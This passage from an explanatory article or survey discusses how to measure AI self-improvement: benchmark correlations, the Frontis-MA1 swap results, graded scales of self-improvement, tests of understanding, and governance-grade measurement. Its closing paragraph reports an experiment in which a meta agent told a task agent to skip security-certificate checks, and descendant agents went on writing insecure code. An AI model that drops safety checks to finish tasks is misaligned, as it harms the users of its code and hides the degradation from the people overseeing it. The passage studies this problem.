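The experiments support the criticism of benchmark scores. On SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, the measures that guided two earlier systems correlated at only 0.27 to 0.44 with how productive an agent's descendants were, while the new estimate correlated at 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot. The new system's best agent solved 56.7% of the SWE-bench tasks used in the search, compared with 53.3% and 50% for the earlier systems' best agents, and the search used 2.38 times less processor time. The agent also worked with a larger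 model and on a different set of tasks, where it matched the best human-designed agents with officially checked results.

The descendants' score reflects whether agents use their changed code to make further changes, and whether this leads to gains. But descendants inherit their ancestor's tools and instructions for doing tasks as well as its skill at editing, so an agent with excellent tools and mediocre editing skill could have successful descendants. This does little harm in a search for the best agent, but it means the score cannot replace a swap.

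### Benchmarks of machine learning engineering

In benchmarks of machine learning engineering, an agent builds a machine learning program, runs it and tries to improve it. This resembles the work of developing AI, so a high score might seem to show that the agent can improve itself.

*Frontis-MA1*, released in July 2026, is a good example. Researchers at Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University trained an existing model with 35 billion weights to draft, improve, debug and combine programs. Its training material came from a collection of 5,758 tasks and included no examples from the benchmarks used to test it. A harness then runs the model in a longer search that keeps and develops promising programs.

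On MLE-Bench Lite, a set of past data science competitions, agents had 12 hours per task on one consumer graphics card. In the same harness, the original model's average medal rate was 39.4% and the trained model's was 60.6%. With a stronger version of the harness, the trained model reached 71.2%.

The researchers also swapped the model and the harness separately on another benchmark, NatureBench Lite. The score is the share of tasks on which the agent matched the best known result.

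| What changed | What stayed fixed | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Harness | 50% | 70% |
| Harness | Model | 20% | 50% |

These comparisons are close to a swap experiment. Two models work on the same tasks in the same harness, and the one that produces better final programs is the better improver, at least of such programs. The results are therefore relevant to the condition that changes lead to an overall gain.

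Frontis-MA1 improves programs entered in data science competitions, not itself. People designed its training, and the benchmark doesn't test whether the model can change that training or use the changed training in the next round. The paper reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a sustained loop in which each upgraded system improves the process that produces its successors. To test for such a loop, researchers could have the original model and the trained model each improve the same training program, train a new model with each improved program, and compare the two new models.

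### Scales of self-improvement

Some researchers prefer to grade systems by how much of the improvement process the systems control. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, a preprint that researchers in China posted on 10 September 2026 proposes five levels. At the lower levels, people do most of the development. At the higher levels, systems increasingly find their own weaknesses and decide what to do about them, and eventually they improve how they improve themselves.

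A scale like this mainly tests whether a system can change its improvement procedure. It is a weak test of whether the changes help, so a system could move up a level by taking over a job it does worse than people did. The scale of automation that Anthropic uses for its research index has the same limitation.

*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) proposes a six-level scale for robots. The highest level, L5, requires independent and controlled evidence that improvement becomes more effective over successive rounds. A robot cannot reach L5 just by having permission to rewrite its training code.

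Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science that a system can't recursively improve itself unless it can also improve its training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. This requirement is too strict for the word "recursive", as the earlier example of the unchanging processor shows. It is a fairer objection to the idea that a program could keep improving without limit. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford University, pointed out that the preprint describes a gradual handover of responsibility, so there may never be an obvious last model built by people.

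### Tests of understanding and generality

Language models made it urgent to work out how to evaluate a system that keeps learning, but researchers around AERA had already asked the question. In *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Bieger, Thórisson, Steunebrink and colleagues objected to measuring such a system by its score on one specialised task, or on a set of tasks at one moment. A system meant to handle tasks its designers did not foresee will change over time, so evaluators need to measure how it adapts.

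In *About Understanding*, from the same year, Thórisson, Steunebrink and others proposed testing whether a system understands a phenomenon by asking the system to predict it, achieve goals that involve it, explain it, and re-create it. For a self-improving agent, the phenomenon could be its own improvement procedure. The agent might have to predict which of two changes will raise its score, slow down a search that uses too much memory, explain why an earlier change failed, and rebuild a part that someone has deleted. An agent that found its improvements by luck would probably fail most of these tests.

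Researchers could use these tests to recognize that a gain won't last, which they can't tell from a score alone. The tests also give evidence of whether a system judges changes well and, if repeated over time, whether it keeps what it has learned. But an agent might explain its own methods perfectly and still find nothing to improve. Improvement also doesn't require understanding, since evolution has produced better designs without it.

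### Measurement fit for governance

In their July 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues call "governance-grade" measurement of self-improvement the field's "most underpopulated niche". To be useful to a regulator, a measurement would have to apply to the systems laboratories actually use, give comparable results for different laboratories, and come from someone other than the developer. It would also have to be precise enough to support decisions such as requiring a review once a system's ability to improve itself has doubled.

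No measurement described here comes close to this. The developers themselves ran the swaps of MetaRSI, the Self-Taught Optimizer and AIDE², each on its own tasks and scoring scale, so a gain of 7.2 points in one can't be compared with a grade of 0.780 in another. Precision is also a problem because it requires repeated runs, which are slow. AIDE²'s main run took eight days for 100 steps. At that pace, the six runs of the ignition test would take about 24 days, and 12 runs per procedure would take about 96. If a system improves itself by training a large model, every run would include that training, and few laboratories could afford to repeat it a dozen times.

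The word "most" is harder to justify. Chen and colleagues describe their collection of papers as a sample, and they limited how many papers each search could return. They sorted the papers by what a system improves, and measurement for governance was not one of their categories. The survey is therefore good evidence that little work of this kind exists, but weaker evidence that every other part of the field has more.

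Since July, researchers have also gained a clear design for testing improvement procedures, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng have published a reporting standard that sets out the evidence each kind of claim needs. The main things still missing are access to laboratories' systems and the money for enough runs.

A regulator would also need to know whether a system keeps its safety restrictions as it improves. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which some of a hyperagent's tasks used websites with untrusted security certificates. In response, the meta agent told the task agent to skip the certificate check. Later agents inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. A swap experiment that scored only whether the code worked would not have detected this.
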